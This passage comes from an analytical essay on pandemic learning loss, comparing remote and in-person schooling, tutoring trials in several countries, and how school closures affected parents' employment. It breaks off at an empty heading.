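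Virginia and Wyoming differ in much besides their schools. Jack and colleagues therefore compared districts with others in the same state and the same commuting zone, a cluster of counties that share a local job market. Such districts had similar case rates, restrictions and job losses. For each district, they worked out what share of the year it had offered full in-person, hybrid or fully remote teaching, and estimated how the change in pass rates varied with those shares. They adjusted for unemployment, the make-up of the pupils, enrolment and the proportion of pupils who sat the tests. For maths, the result comes down to a simple formula:

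points saved, compared with a fully remote year = 13.4 × in-person share of the year + 7.2 × hybrid share of the year

For English the two numbers are 8.3 and 5.4. In a district that offered full in-person teaching all year, the maths pass rate fell 13.4 points less than in one that stayed remote all year. In a class of thirty, that is four more children passing. Comparing districts across a whole state or within a single county gives similar estimates (14.0 and 12.8 points).

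If the effect is proportional to time in class, a district that taught remotely until January and then opened full time would lose 6.7 fewer points in maths, and about 4.2 fewer in English, than if it had stayed remote all year. A hybrid timetable in the first half of the year, instead of remote teaching, would reduce the maths loss by another 3.6 points.

| How the district spent the year | Points saved in maths | Points saved in English |
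|---|---|---|
| Fully remote | 0 | 0 |
| Half remote, half in person | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Hybrid all year | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Half hybrid, half in person | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| In person all year | 13.4 | 8.3 |

The formula assumes that learning loss is proportional to time spent in remote schooling, which may be too simple. The first month of remote lessons may do less damage than the sixth, or a district that kept switching may have lost time with every switch. The hybrid results offer a rough check. Pupils on hybrid timetables spent very roughly half their time in school, and their districts got 54 percent of the full benefit of in-person schooling in maths and 65 percent in English. That is close enough to proportional for this example.

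The 13.4-point figure is probably too low for a child who attended in person, since some pupils in open districts stayed at home. Fewer pupils also took the 2021 tests in districts with more remote teaching, and the missing pupils tended to come from groups with lower average scores. If the adjustments did not fully account for this, the remote districts' results would look better than they should.

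Pass rates also miss many changes in learning, since a child who falls from far above the passing mark to just above it still passes. Jack and colleagues therefore also looked at the lowest and highest score bands. In maths, a full year in person cut the share of pupils in the lowest band by about 10 percentage points and raised the share in the highest by about 2. The maths advantage of in-person teaching was much larger for younger children, at 24.1 points in grade 4 and 5.7 in grade 7. This may be because younger children are still learning to manage their own attention, although Jack and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data.

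The in-person advantage of 13.4 points in maths is slightly larger than the average fall of 12.8, but fully open districts would still have lost ground, because the average district was already partly open. Districts offered in-person teaching for an average of 35.4 percent of the year and hybrid teaching for 41.9 percent. By the formula, that reduced the average district's loss by about 7.8 points. A fully remote district would then have lost about 20.6 points (12.8 plus 7.8), and a fully open one about 7.2 (20.6 minus 13.4). So even if every district had opened full time in autumn 2020, more than half of the average fall in maths would still have happened. The same calculation for English gives 3.7 of the 6.8 points. This is a rough calculation, but it shows that a very large gap between remote and open districts is compatible with a large fall in both.

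Some of that remaining fall may come from school closures. Every district closed in the spring of 2020, including those that opened fully in the autumn, and the comparison can't detect a loss they all shared.

### Reopened districts that lost more than remote ones

In October 2022 a team led by Thomas Kane of Harvard and Sean Reardon of Stanford published the Education Recovery Scorecard's first results for individual districts, covering about 4,000 districts in 29 states. Chalkbeat's *Remote learning not ‘primary’ driver of academic losses, new analysis suggests* (2022) describes the findings. In the median district, pupils in spring 2022 were about half a grade level behind pupils of the same age in spring 2019 in maths, and about a quarter of a grade level behind in reading. Districts that had stayed remote lost more on average, clearly in maths and to some degree in reading. But many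 districts that had gone back in person lost more than districts that had stayed remote.

Kane was "really surprised", because his earlier research had found a strong link between remote learning and learning loss, and the public discussion, he said, had suggested that "the only thing driving achievement losses would be remote learning". Reardon thought remote learning was "probably a small piece" of all the ways the pandemic had affected children.

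This finding conflicts with Jack and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two teams were mostly answering different questions. Jack and colleagues asked how much difference schooling mode made on average between otherwise similar districts. Kane and Reardon also asked how much of the variation between districts schooling mode explained. A cause can have a substantial average effect and still leave most of the variation unexplained if many other things vary too.

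*School District and Community Factors Associated With Learning Loss* (Fahle, Kane and colleagues, 2023), the same team's fuller analysis, covered about 7,800 districts in 41 states. Among districts with few Black, Hispanic or Native American pupils, those that taught almost entirely in person lost about a third of a grade in maths, and those that spent nearly the whole year remote or hybrid lost about 0.45. Among districts with many such pupils, the figures were about 0.5 and 0.8. So schooling mode made a difference of roughly a tenth to a third of a grade. Individual districts' losses ranged from almost nothing to a full grade, so some open districts very likely did worse than some remote ones.

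Jack and colleagues also used earlier tests, taken at the end of the remote year. The Harvard-Stanford team used tests taken a year later, when nearly all American pupils had been back in classrooms for months and some of the gap had probably closed.

To look for other causes of the losses, Fahle and colleagues compared groups of pupils within the same district. Black, Hispanic and White pupils had lost about the same amount of ground, and poor pupils had lost slightly less than the others. If the main causes had been household problems, such as a lost job or a missing laptop, poorer children should have lost more ground than their better-off classmates. The researchers concluded that the causes lay mostly in the district or the community. This is evidence against the argument that children fell behind because their own parents were out of work, but hardship across a whole town could still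 have affected every child in it.

They tested eight such factors. Maths losses were larger where restrictions disrupted daily life more, by 0.06 of a grade per standard deviation of disruption, and where more people died of COVID. Losses were smaller where more people voted and returned their census forms, which the researchers took as a sign of trust in institutions. No factor explained much by itself, and accounting for all eight together barely reduced the estimated effect of remote schooling.

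Maths losses were about 0.03 of a grade smaller where 10 percent more of the children had a computer and broadband at home. If poor connections had made remote schooling fail, this advantage should have been bigger in districts that stayed remote longer, but it was not reliably so. Fahle and colleagues suspect that broadband mostly reflected family wealth. Their result gives some support to West's claim that the problems with remote schooling went beyond access to technology.

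Schools may still be responsible for part of what is attributed to "community factors," because the quality of a district's remote lessons, which hardly anyone measured, is itself a district-level factor. It may explain why some remote districts lost far more learning than others with the same unemployment and death rates. The weak-test reading predicts this wide spread among remote districts, but the wide spread among open districts and the remaining gap between the two groups are harder to explain on that reading.

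### Other countries, and Sweden

Pupils outside the United States also lost learning. A 2023 meta-analysis by Betthäuser and colleagues, which Fahle and colleagues cite, pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found that achievement gaps between richer and poorer pupils had consistently widened. Jack and colleagues cite several systematic reviews that found learning losses where pupils had limited access to classrooms. Most studies of the first closures, in spring 2020, come from Europe.

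Most studies available to such a meta-analysis are simple before-and-after comparisons, and pooling them doesn't separate the effect of the closures from everything else that happened in 2020. Comparison with a country that kept its schools open would help, and researchers usually choose Sweden.

OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* compares school closures with scores on PISA, the test that the organisation gives to 15-year-olds around the world every few years. Across 29 school systems, closures between February and June 2020 ranged from none in Sweden to around 20 weeks in Costa Rica and Colombia. (The Oxford database mentioned earlier records some closure in Sweden during 2020, probably because it counts partial closures.) The length of closure does not seem to have been decisive, because reading scores fell by about 21 points in Sweden and about 9 in Colombia, and did not change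 significantly in Costa Rica. The OECD's rule of thumb is that 20 points is about a year of learning.

Three countries with little in common can't prove much, but the Swedish result is hard to reconcile with the idea that closing buildings was the whole problem. The OECD cautiously suggests that good remote lessons, family resources and later catch-up work could offset a closure, and that the pandemic may have sped up deeper changes in habits. For example, the share of fourth-graders who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7 percent in 2019 to 14.8 percent in 2023, on average in OECD countries. A school system that stayed open throughout could still lose teaching time this way.

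Sweden is also a poor control group because its reading scores trended steeply downward over the whole decade from 2015 to 2025, by the equivalent of 36 points. Some of the fall after 2020 would presumably have happened anyway.

### A decline that began before the pandemic

The same is true of the United States. *From Learning Recession to Learning Recovery* (Education Scorecard, 2026), by researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth, uses a Stanford database that puts the results of roughly 70 million pupils from 2009 to 2025 on one national scale. Scores in maths and reading rose for two decades, then began to fall in 2013 (Donald, 2026, *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds*). Kane described the pandemic as a sudden collapse after seven years of gradual decline.

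The pandemic seemed to speed up the decline in maths but not in reading. Reading scores fell at a similar yearly rate in 2017–19, 2019–22 and 2022–24, according to a passage of the report that Good Morning America quotes.

Fahle and colleagues had already seen this in their 2023 data. The average district's reading score fell by 0.31 of a grade between 2019 and 2022, but it had also fallen by about 0.21 over the previous three years. About two-thirds of the reading loss therefore continued the earlier decline, and only about 0.10 of a grade was new. Maths scores had been roughly flat from 2016 to 2019, so the whole maths loss of about half a grade was new.

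The totals for the decade fit this. The Jerusalem Post reports that by 2025, pupils were about 0.6 of a grade behind their 2015 counterparts in reading and 0.4 behind in maths. The samples differ a little, so the comparison is rough, but in maths the decade's loss is no bigger than the loss of 2019–22, while in reading it is about twice as big. The decline in maths therefore looks much more like the result of a single shock.

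Nobody has a good explanation of the older decline. In Chalkbeat's *Tom Kane has tracked years of U.S. test scores*, Kane suggests it may have happened because states stopped holding schools to account for test results or because teenagers took up social media, but he admits that the evidence for both theories is circumstantial. Scores have dropped among young children who mostly aren't on social media, and accountability seems to have helped maths most, while the most stubborn decline is in reading.

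Results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the federal test given to a sample of pupils, are consistent with both pandemic losses and a longer decline. Its long-term series, published in June 2026, puts 13-year-olds' reading at about its 1971 level, Education Week (2026) reports, and their maths has stagnated after a decline that started in 2012. Nine-year-olds' scores had risen slightly since 2022, according to Education Next's *Putting Pandemic Learning Loss in Perspective*. These younger children were not yet in school when the buildings closed, while the 13-year-olds were in the early grades. One would expect this pattern if remote schooling had a lasting effect on particular year groups, but a fall that started in 2012 must have other causes as well.

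Some 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took part in PISA 2025, whose results the OECD (2026) published in September. Average scores across OECD countries were the lowest ever recorded in maths and reading. Since 2015, reading scores had dropped by 28 points, about a year and a half of learning, and maths scores by 22.

Here too, maths follows the pandemic more closely than reading does. The OECD average in maths stayed near its 2003 level until 2018, then fell by a record 15 points by 2022. But the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) reports that it fell by another 9 points between 2022 and 2025, after schools had reopened. Reading had already peaked around 2012. It fell by about 11 points between 2018 and 2022, and by about 14 between 2022 and 2025.

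School closures could still reasonably explain the 2025 results. The pupils who took the 2025 test were ten or eleven when the pandemic began, and Jack and colleagues found the largest effects at about that age. The 2022 group had been about thirteen. A child who misses part of grade 4 may do worse in every later grade, so some effects of closures could appear years afterward. Fahle and colleagues found a similar pattern before the pandemic. When a year group's scores dropped sharply in one grade, they had not recovered by grade 8.

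Delay can't easily explain the Swedish scores, though, or why well-off pupils fell furthest in reading across the OECD, since they generally had the best conditions for learning at home. Other things also changed after 2022, including the arrival of chatbots. PISA 2025 found that pupils who said they did not use AI to draft their written assignments outscored those who did. Weaker writers may be keener to have a draft written for them, so the gap is weak evidence that using AI lowered scores. Still, a fall measured in 2025 may partly reflect other changes in the five years since schools first closed.

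The fall in US maths scores comes closest to a one-off shock. Scores dropped by 13 points between 2018 and 2022 and had not changed significantly by 2025, according to K-12 Dive.

### Why the gap between remote and open districts survives

School closures cannot explain the whole fall in scores. Reading scores were already falling before the closures, scores also fell in districts that stayed open, and in many countries they kept falling after every school had reopened. Fortune (2026) concluded from the new Scorecard that COVID may have been "more accelerant than cause".

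The 13.4 points are the difference between neighbouring districts over the same two years, not the whole fall, so any older decline the districts shared cancels out. Phones can't explain the gap either, unless children in the district that taught remotely took to them much faster that year than children a few miles away.

If scores in remote districts were already falling faster than those in neighbouring districts before the pandemic, remote schooling might not explain their larger losses. Fahle and colleagues checked for this by subtracting each district's change between 2016 and 2019 from its change between 2019 and 2022. Districts that had spent more time in remote or hybrid teaching still lost more in both reading and maths. Something else, not covered by the eight factors or the other adjustments, may also have hit remote districts harder in 2020–21. Jack and colleagues concede that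 they can't rule this out, since schooling mode was not random. To explain the results, though, it would have to be large and stop at district boundaries.

The gap has since shrunk a great deal. In a later analysis reported by Chalkbeat, Oster and Halloran found that districts that were fully remote in 2020–21 were still 1 to 2 percentage points behind those that had reopened quickly, a difference Oster called "largely insignificant". Some of this is real recovery, but some of it occurs because each year the oldest pupils leave the tested grades and children who were never taught remotely enter them. A district's average can therefore recover completely while the teenagers who were in grade 4 in 2020 are still behind, and these figures don't track those pupils.

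Districts that reopened quickly have not fully recovered either. Chalkbeat takes this to mean that most of the remaining loss did not come from the disputed reopening decisions of autumn 2020. That is probably right, but it doesn't show how much harm the first closures did in spring 2020, when no American district stayed open to serve as a comparison.

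## Whether pupils lost teaching or supervision

Pupils in districts that opened their classrooms in 2020–21 fell behind less than pupils in neighbouring districts that stayed remote, but this does not show whether the teacher's explanations or the presence of an adult made the difference. If it was the adult's presence, a pupil alone with an excellent tutor on a laptop could have fallen behind almost as far as the remote pupils did. Researchers in Germany asked how pupils spent the day when they were not in school. Others, in Italy, Botswana and elsewhere, gave pupils at home a person to talk to and measured the effect.

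### How German pupils spent the day

In June 2020 Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 and Educational Inequality*, asked 1,099 German parents how their youngest school-age child had spent a typical weekday before and during the closures. Time on schoolwork, including time at school, fell from 7.4 hours a day to 3.6. Pupils spent about five fewer hours a day at school and made up only 1.2 of them by studying more at home. Time spent on television, computer games and social and online media rose from 4.0 hours a day to 5.2, while time spent on reading, music, art and exercise rose only from 2.9 to 3.2.

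The researchers counted pupils as low achievers if their marks in maths and German were below the median for their type of school. Before the closures, these pupils spent about as long on schoolwork as the others did. They then lost 4.1 hours a day, while high achievers lost 3.7. Over a ten-week closure, which is 50 school days, that comes to:

- low achievers: 4.1 × 50 = 205 hours lost
- high achievers: 3.7 × 50 = 185 hours lost
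- extra loss for low achievers: 20 hours

The twenty extra hours that low achievers lost equal a little under three ordinary days of schoolwork, which is small beside the 185 hours that better pupils lost too. If low achievers fell much further behind, it was probably more because they learned little in the hours they did work than because they missed those extra hours. The gap in screen time grew faster, widening by 0.7 hours a day, or 35 hours over the same ten weeks. Low achievers ended up spending 6.3 hours a day on screens, nearly twice as long as on schoolwork.

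German pupils lost most of their teaching as well as their supervision, so the drop in study time doesn't by itself show that children stop working when no adult is watching. Boys lost half an hour a day more than girls and spent much of the time on computer games. But according to parents, 45 percent of pupils never had a live online lesson with their class, and 45 percent never had individual contact with a teacher. Nearly all pupils got worksheets. A child who can't do a question and has nobody to ask will often give up, and a parent who reports two hours of schoolwork that day can't tell us whether the child was stuck or bored. Grewenig and colleagues expected weak pupils to have more reason to do something else because they gain less from studying alone, which means that poor teaching can also reduce study time.

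Children of university graduates lost 3.7 hours a day, about the same as the 3.8 lost by other children. Graduates are presumably better at explaining homework, so having a parent who could explain it does not seem to have made much difference to how long a child worked. This is some evidence that the hours fell because pupils lost supervision rather than teaching, though children of graduates may still have learned more in the same time.

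Low achievers also got less help from both school and home. They were 13 percentage points less likely than high achievers to have live lessons more than once a week, and their parents spent 0.9 hours a day learning with them, compared with 1.2 hours for high achievers. Because they had less of both teaching and supervision, the survey can't show which shortage harmed them.

### When live lessons became daily

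German schools closed again in the winter of 2020–21. For *The Legacy of Covid-19 in Education*, Werner and Woessmann (2022) surveyed 2,045 parents in February and March 2021, including 513 who had also answered an earlier survey. In those 513 families, children's schoolwork rose from 3.7 hours a day in the first closure to 4.6 in the second, still nearly three hours short of normal. The share of schools that taught the whole class live every day increased from 7 to 25 percent.

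Werner and Woessmann then looked at which school practices went with longer study hours. Among children who had studied equally long in the first closure and had similar families and homes, those whose schools now taught live every day studied about 1.1 hours a day more. Live lessons several times a week made no clear difference, and neither did educational software, videos, feedback on completed work or individual conversations with a teacher.

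A daily live lesson provides both instruction and supervision, and some of the 1.1 hours must be the lesson itself. But if the lesson accounted for all of it, lessons three or four times a week should have added a good part of an hour, and their estimated effect is close to zero. That estimate is imprecise and comes from a few hundred families, so it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a daily lesson works as a timetable, giving a twelve-year-old a reason to be out of bed and at a desk by a certain time every morning. Schools that managed daily lessons may also have been better run in ways the survey missed.

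About 56 percent of parents thought their child learned less per hour at home than at school, and 22 percent thought the child learned more. Among parents of high achievers, 58 percent said their child concentrated well at home, compared with 40 percent among parents of low achievers. Neither a quiet room nor a reliable internet connection was clearly linked to how long a child studied. The internet result fits what Fahle and colleagues found about broadband in American districts.

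### A student tutor on a screen

Unlike surveys, experiments can help separate the effects of what pupils lacked from the effects of everything else about their homes. The best-known experiment began two weeks after Italy closed its schools in March 2020. In *Apart but Connected*, Carlana and La Ferrara (2025) tested a free programme in which university students volunteered to tutor struggling pupils in grades 6 to 8 by video. Head teachers put forward children who were behind, and 1,059 applied. The researchers chose 530 at random to get a tutor. Nearly 2,000 university students had volunteered, but there was money to train and support only 523.

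The tutors were not teachers, but they could get advice from a team of education experts. They mostly helped with homework, usually in maths. Pupils had about 14 sessions over five weeks. Three hours a week of one-to-one tutoring raised maths performance by 0.22 SD, on a measure that combined marks, whether the pupil failed the subject, and a short standardized test. The researchers ran the programme again in 2022, when Italian schools were open, and found a gain of 0.20 SD.

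Pupils gained about as much from tutoring in 2020, when they had no teacher in the room, as in 2022, when they had one all day. If the tutor mainly replaced the supervision that remote schooling had taken away, the effect should have been much larger during the closure. The similar gains suggest that the tutor supplied something an ordinary school day also lacks, most likely one person's full attention to one child's mistakes. However, the estimates are imprecise and the two rounds involved different pupils, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

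The time pupils spent on homework also suggests that they had lost teaching rather than supervision. Three hours of tutoring a week is about 26 minutes a day, but tutored pupils reported only 7 more minutes of homework a day than the others, even counting their time with the tutor. They must have spent nearly 20 minutes less a day working alone. Carlana and La Ferrara conclude that tutoring may have worked mainly by replacing inefficient solitary study with better study.

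In 2020 the researchers also randomly assigned some pupils to six hours of tutoring a week instead of three. The gain on the standardized test was 0.16 SD with three hours and about 0.44 SD with six. In 2022 they assigned some pupils to share a tutor with one other child. The gain on the combined measure was 0.11 SD in pairs and 0.20 SD one to one. A shared tutor still expects both pupils to turn up, so should be nearly as good at keeping them working, but has less time for each pupil's difficulties. The smaller gain in pairs is therefore weak evidence that explanations tailored to each pupil matter, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

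Other results look more like effects of supervision. Teachers reported that only 57 percent of untutored pupils regularly attended their school's online classes during the closure. The share was 10 points higher among tutored pupils, although the tutors had nothing to do with those classes. A pupil who has promised to go over homework with someone has a reason to attend the lesson that sets it. Surveys of families may overstate attendance, since 88 percent of parents said their child attended regularly, as did 83 percent of the children. German parents' reports of 3.6 hours a day may also be too high.

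Tutoring also raised an index of well-being, which covered happiness and symptoms of depression, by 0.16 SD in 2020, and it made pupils more ambitious and gave them a stronger sense of control over their lives. None of these effects appeared in 2022. Apparently a friendly student tutor online improved children's mood when they saw hardly anyone outside the family, but made very little difference once they were back among friends. Carlana and La Ferrara infer that better mood did not cause the maths gains, since maths scores also rose in 2022, when mood did not improve. That inference is fair, but the indexes measured mood, plans and persistence, not whether a pupil felt obliged to be ready when the tutor called, which is the part of the relationship that matters most here.

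The test is the weakest part of the trial. In 2020, 88 percent of tutored pupils completed the final survey and test, but only 46 percent of the others did. The untutored pupils who completed them tended to come from better-educated families, which would make tutoring look less effective than it was, but a gap that large could also bias the results in other ways. School records, which cover all the pupils, show smaller effects than the test. Tutoring raised maths marks by about 0.1 SD in both years and, in 2020, cut the share of pupils failing maths by 4.4 percentage points, from 18 percent.

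The result has also not held everywhere. A pilot in the United States that paired college volunteers with middle school pupils online produced gains of 0.07 SD in maths and 0.04 SD in reading, both too small to distinguish from zero (Kraft et al., 2022, *Online Tutoring by College Volunteers*).

### Tutoring by telephone

Many families in poorer countries had no computer but did have a phone. *Experimental evidence on learning using low-tech when school is out*, by Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng, compared two ways of using phones for teaching in Botswana. Some families got weekly texts with maths problems, while others got the texts plus a phone call in which an instructor worked through the problems with the child. The texts and calls raised learning by 0.12 standard deviations. Texts alone did not improve maths skills, according to J-PAL's *Limiting Learning Loss using Phone-based Programming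 during Covid-19 in Botswana*.

*Building Resilient Education Systems* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2023) reports trials of phone tutoring in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. Instructors called each child for 20 minutes a week over eight weeks, less than three hours in all. They tested the child often and taught the next skill the child needed, which for most was far below grade level. Only 7 percent could do basic division at the start. The calls raised learning by an average of 0.30 to 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 for text messages alone. Government teachers did as well as charity staff. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford reports that in Uganda, 48 percent of Grade 4 pupils who got calls could divide by the end, compared with 10 percent of those who got none.

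The average depends heavily on Uganda. A presentation of the same trials, *Building resilient education systems*, reports effects of 0.09 SD in Kenya, 0.14 in Nepal, 0.21 in India, 0.45 in the Philippines and 0.89 in Uganda. Without Uganda, the simple average is 0.22, close to the Italian result. The trials ran roughly in that order, and the researchers think the effects grew because instructors got better at matching lessons to each child. But schools in Uganda and the Philippines also stayed shut for especially long. Children there may have had the least other support, and a short call can do more for a child who is getting no other help.

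*Low Cost, Big Gains*, from the American research centre CRPE, reports that tutors in these programmes spoke by phone to the child and a parent together, and that the average gain was three times as large when parents led the second half of the sessions. This was so even when the parents had not mastered the maths themselves, so some of what they added must have been attention and encouragement. CRPE does not explain how the trials measured this, and parents who were willing to lead a session may have been unusually committed. Still, it is the best sign in these trials that an adult with no subject knowledge can help a child learn, which von Ahn's forecast requires.

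When *Nature* published the five trials in September 2026, Angrist (2026) wrote in *How do we keep children learning when schools have to close* that remote learning is a fallback for when school is unavailable, and that children need teachers, other children and the social life of a school.

### Online courses that had time to plan

The tutoring trials compared pupils who had an online tutor with pupils who had none, so they could not show what is lost when the same teaching moves from a room to a screen. Experiments with college students come closer. In *Is It Live or Is It Internet?* (2013), Figlio, Rush and Yin randomly assigned students in a large introductory economics course to attend lectures or watch them online. Those who attended did modestly better, and the advantage was larger for men, Hispanic students and those with weaker records. The explanations were identical, so something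 about being there must have made the difference.

Kofoed, Gebhart and colleagues, in *Zooming to Class?* (2024), ran a similar experiment at West Point, the American military academy, in autumn 2020. They randomly assigned 551 students in a compulsory economics course to classroom or live video lessons. Final grades were about 0.2 SD lower online, and the loss was largest for students already at academic risk. Online students found it harder to concentrate and felt less connected to their instructors and classmates.

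West Point cadets are adults who live under close discipline and have to attend class. If even they learned less when a live teacher moved to a screen, absences can't explain most of the loss. It more likely came from cadets' attention drifting during class, which a teacher in the room could have noticed. The pandemic may have contributed, but it affected both the cadets taught online and those taught in person.

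Pupils at American virtual charter schools learn remotely and get much less teaching than pupils at ordinary schools. Stanford researchers estimated the year's lag in maths mentioned earlier by matching online pupils in 2015 with similar pupils at ordinary public schools. Online pupils gained about 0.25 SD less in maths each year and 0.1 SD less in reading. In the same year, Gill and colleagues at the research firm Mathematica surveyed the virtual schools' head teachers. They named keeping pupils engaged as their greatest challenge nearly three times as often as anything else. Many of the schools also expected parents to help actively with teaching, so families had to provide the supervision that the schools did not.

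Matching can't rule out that families chose these schools because something had already gone wrong for the child. But the head teachers' complaint that they had trouble getting pupils to do the lessons is hard to explain by that alone. Their schools had prepared lessons, working technology and years of practice.

### Can teaching be separated from the commitment?

Schueler and Rodriguez-Segura tried to separate teaching from supervision in *A Cautionary Tale of Tutoring Hard-to-Reach Students in Kenya*. While school buildings were shut, they randomly divided 105 schools, with 8,319 pupils, into three groups. In one group, teachers rang pupils once a week for five minutes to check on them. In another, they rang for 15 minutes and included a short maths lesson. The third group got no calls. According to the trial's registration, *Individualized Academic Support for Hard-to-Reach Students in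 the Time of Coronavirus* (Rodriguez-Segura and Schueler, 2021), the longer call contained everything in the shorter one. Comparing the five-minute call with no call tests the effect of accountability alone, and comparing the two calls shows what the lesson added.

After seven weeks, pupils who got calls were more likely to feel that their teachers cared about them. The five-minute calls had no effect on maths. The 15-minute calls lowered maths scores among pupils who came back when the schools reopened. The researchers think these calls took time from better uses. They note that the weaker pupils who stood to gain most were the least likely to return and sit the test. The calls may therefore have helped some children who weren't tested.

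*Live Tutoring Calls Did Not Improve Learning during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 4,399 primary pupils whose lessons came by radio. Teachers were meant to call some of the pupils every week and follow a script based on the latest broadcast, but they made only about half of the calls. Children and parents did a little more educational activity, but test scores in maths and language did not change. About a third of the pupils who got calls never listened to the radio lessons.

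Side by side, the trials look like this:

| Trial | What the person did | Effect on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, one to one | Three hours a week of help with homework | 0.22 SD in 2020, 0.20 SD in 2022 |
| Italy, in pairs (2022) | The same, for two pupils at once | 0.11 SD, not clearly above zero |
| Botswana, texts and calls | Worked through the week's problems by phone | 0.12 SD |
| Five countries, texts and calls | 20 minutes a week at the child's own level | 0.30–0.35 SD on average |
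| Five countries, texts only | Nothing: the child got messages alone | 0.08 SD on average |
| Kenya, five-minute calls | Checked on the pupil | None |
| Kenya, 15-minute calls | Checked and gave a lesson for the pupil's grade | Lower among pupils who returned |
| Sierra Leone | Asked scripted questions about radio lessons | None |

All the calls gave children contact with a teacher, but only the calls that worked also gave them lessons chosen for the individual child. This is the strongest evidence that instruction, and in particular fitting it to the child, accounted for much of the benefit. It also supports optimism about AI, since software should be good at choosing the next problem from a child's last answer.

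However, Crawfurd and colleagues list other differences between the phone trials. The two that failed used schoolteachers and tried to reach every child on the register, while the earlier successful trials mostly used charity staff or university students and asked families to sign up. Angrist and colleagues have since found that government teachers do as well as charity staff when they use the targeted lessons, so the choice of staff is unlikely to explain the difference in results. The sign-up is a more plausible explanation, because a family that agrees to a weekly call has already made a small commitment. Crawfurd and colleagues also describe a trial in Bangladesh in which university volunteers rang mothers and children. Maths scores rose by 0.56 SD, and the mothers spent 22 more minutes a day on their children's learning.

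The Kenyan calls are also a weak substitute for supervision. A classroom teacher sees within a minute or two that a child has stopped writing, while someone who phones for five minutes once a week finds out days later, if the child admits it. The calls' lack of effect on maths shows that a weekly reminder is not enough, but it shows very little about how much an adult in the room helps.

Tutors can't do much for pupils who don't turn up. According to The Hechinger Report, schools in Northern California offered almost 1,000 young pupils 20 to 30 sessions of online reading tutoring during the school day in the spring of 2023. Only one in five got that many, and the rest did not do much better than pupils who had no tutoring. On-demand online tutoring, where the pupil has to ask for help, gets little use. Amanda Neitzel, a tutoring researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told The Hechinger Report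 that good tutoring means working with the same person over time, which on-demand services can seldom arrange. Pupils treat AI tutors much like on-demand services, and few open one unless prompted.

Distance alone does not stop children learning. An Italian twelve-year-old improved in maths with online lessons from a stranger in Milan, and children in Uganda learned to divide over the phone. But in every arrangement that clearly worked, someone had agreed to be there at a set time and would know if the child did not turn up. Software that explains just as well might produce the same gains, or it might produce none because children stop using it.

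The comparison suggested earlier, between pupils who use the same AI tutor with and without an adult, could test this if the adult taught nothing. That would be hard to arrange, because an adult who asks a child whether the exercises are done will hear which ones went wrong, and most people would then try to explain.

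## How much parents' jobs depend on school hours

School closures had surprisingly small effects on parents' employment, and in the newest American study no effect is detectable under the strictest controls. Economists had expected closures to push a great many parents out of work, because parents need someone to look after their children during working hours, even if that person teaches nothing.

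### Parents who worked less

The largest estimates come from the first closures. *Schooling and Parental Labor Supply* (Amuedo-Dorantes, Marcén and colleagues, 2023) uses data up to May 2020 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate, to study two-parent households with children aged 6 to 12. It compares states where schools closed earlier with states where they closed later, adjusting for stay-at-home orders and business closures. Among parents who were still working, closures cut fathers' weekly hours by 12 percent and mothers' by 15 percent, or about five hours each. Mothers also became 8 percentage points less likely to have a job.

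These figures are probably too high. Nearly every American school had closed by April, so the comparison relies on differences of a few weeks in when schools closed, while the whole economy was shutting down. The average hours of mothers who kept working also fell by only 2.5 percent. If closures cut those hours by 15 percent, something else must have raised them by almost as much. Perhaps mothers with short hours lost their jobs first, which would raise the average among those who kept working.

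From the autumn, school districts made different choices, which made better comparisons possible. Garcia and Cowan (2022), in *The Impact of School and Childcare Closures on Labor Market Outcomes*, studied August 2020 to April 2021. They counted a school as closed in any month when phone-location data showed at least 50% fewer visits than in the same month of 2019. They then compared parents of children aged 5 to 17 with other adults in the same county, assuming that school closures affect the working hours of parents but not of their childless neighbours. Going from all schools open to all schools closed reduced mothers' work by 1.3 hours a week and fathers' by 1.5. The share working full time (at least 35 hours a week) fell by 3.8 percentage points among mothers and 2.5 among fathers, mostly because they moved to part-time work. The effect on whether parents worked at all was too small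 to distinguish from zero.

Garcia and Cowan's 2024 version included parents of younger children and combined school closures with childcare centre closures, which rose and fell together too closely to separate. This time closures also made parents less likely to be working, by 1.8 percentage points for women and 1.0 for men, and weekly hours fell by 0.9 for mothers and 1.8 for fathers. About 24.6 million American mothers had jobs before the pandemic, and on average 38 percent of schools and childcare centres were closed. The estimate implies that closures kept about 168,000 mothers (24.6 million × 0.018 × 0.38) and about 100,000 fathers from working, which is under 1 percent of working parents.

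*Schools, Job Flexibility, and Married Women's Labor Supply* (Hansen, Sabia and Schaller, 2022) covers school closures and reopenings from September 2019 to October 2021. It excludes people who work in schools, including 9 percent of married mothers, because a dinner lady can lose her job when a school closes whether or not she has children. When schools in an area went from almost empty to almost full, married mothers became 3.3 percentage points more likely to be at work. Those with jobs worked 0.76 hours more a week, and the share working remotely fell by 3 points. Single mothers, fathers and childless women showed no clear change. The pandemic effect is similar in size to that in an earlier study cited in the paper, which found that sending a five-year-old to public kindergarten raised married mothers' employment by 4.8 points.

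Other studies also find that mothers adjusted more than fathers. Garcia and Cowan describe work by Collins and colleagues on the gap between the shares of fathers and mothers who had a job or were looking for one. Between 2019 and September 2020, that gap grew by five percentage points in states that taught younger pupils mostly remotely, and by one point in states that taught them mostly in person or on hybrid timetables. In Canada, *The Effect of School Disruptions on Parental Labor Supply* (Lillard, Sabia and colleagues, 2026) used closure records from 141 cities and found that restrictions on in-person schooling cut employment among mothers with partners by about 2 percentage points, while fathers responded much less.

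In Chile, however, Heggeness and León found in *Heterogeneous Effects of School Reopenings on the Labor Supply of Parents* that mothers' participation in the labour force fell by 5.1 percentage points one month after schools partly reopened. One possible reason is that a partial timetable is hard to work around. A mother who has to take a child to school at nine and collect him at noon may be less free to work than one whose sister looks after him all day.

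### What stricter controls remove

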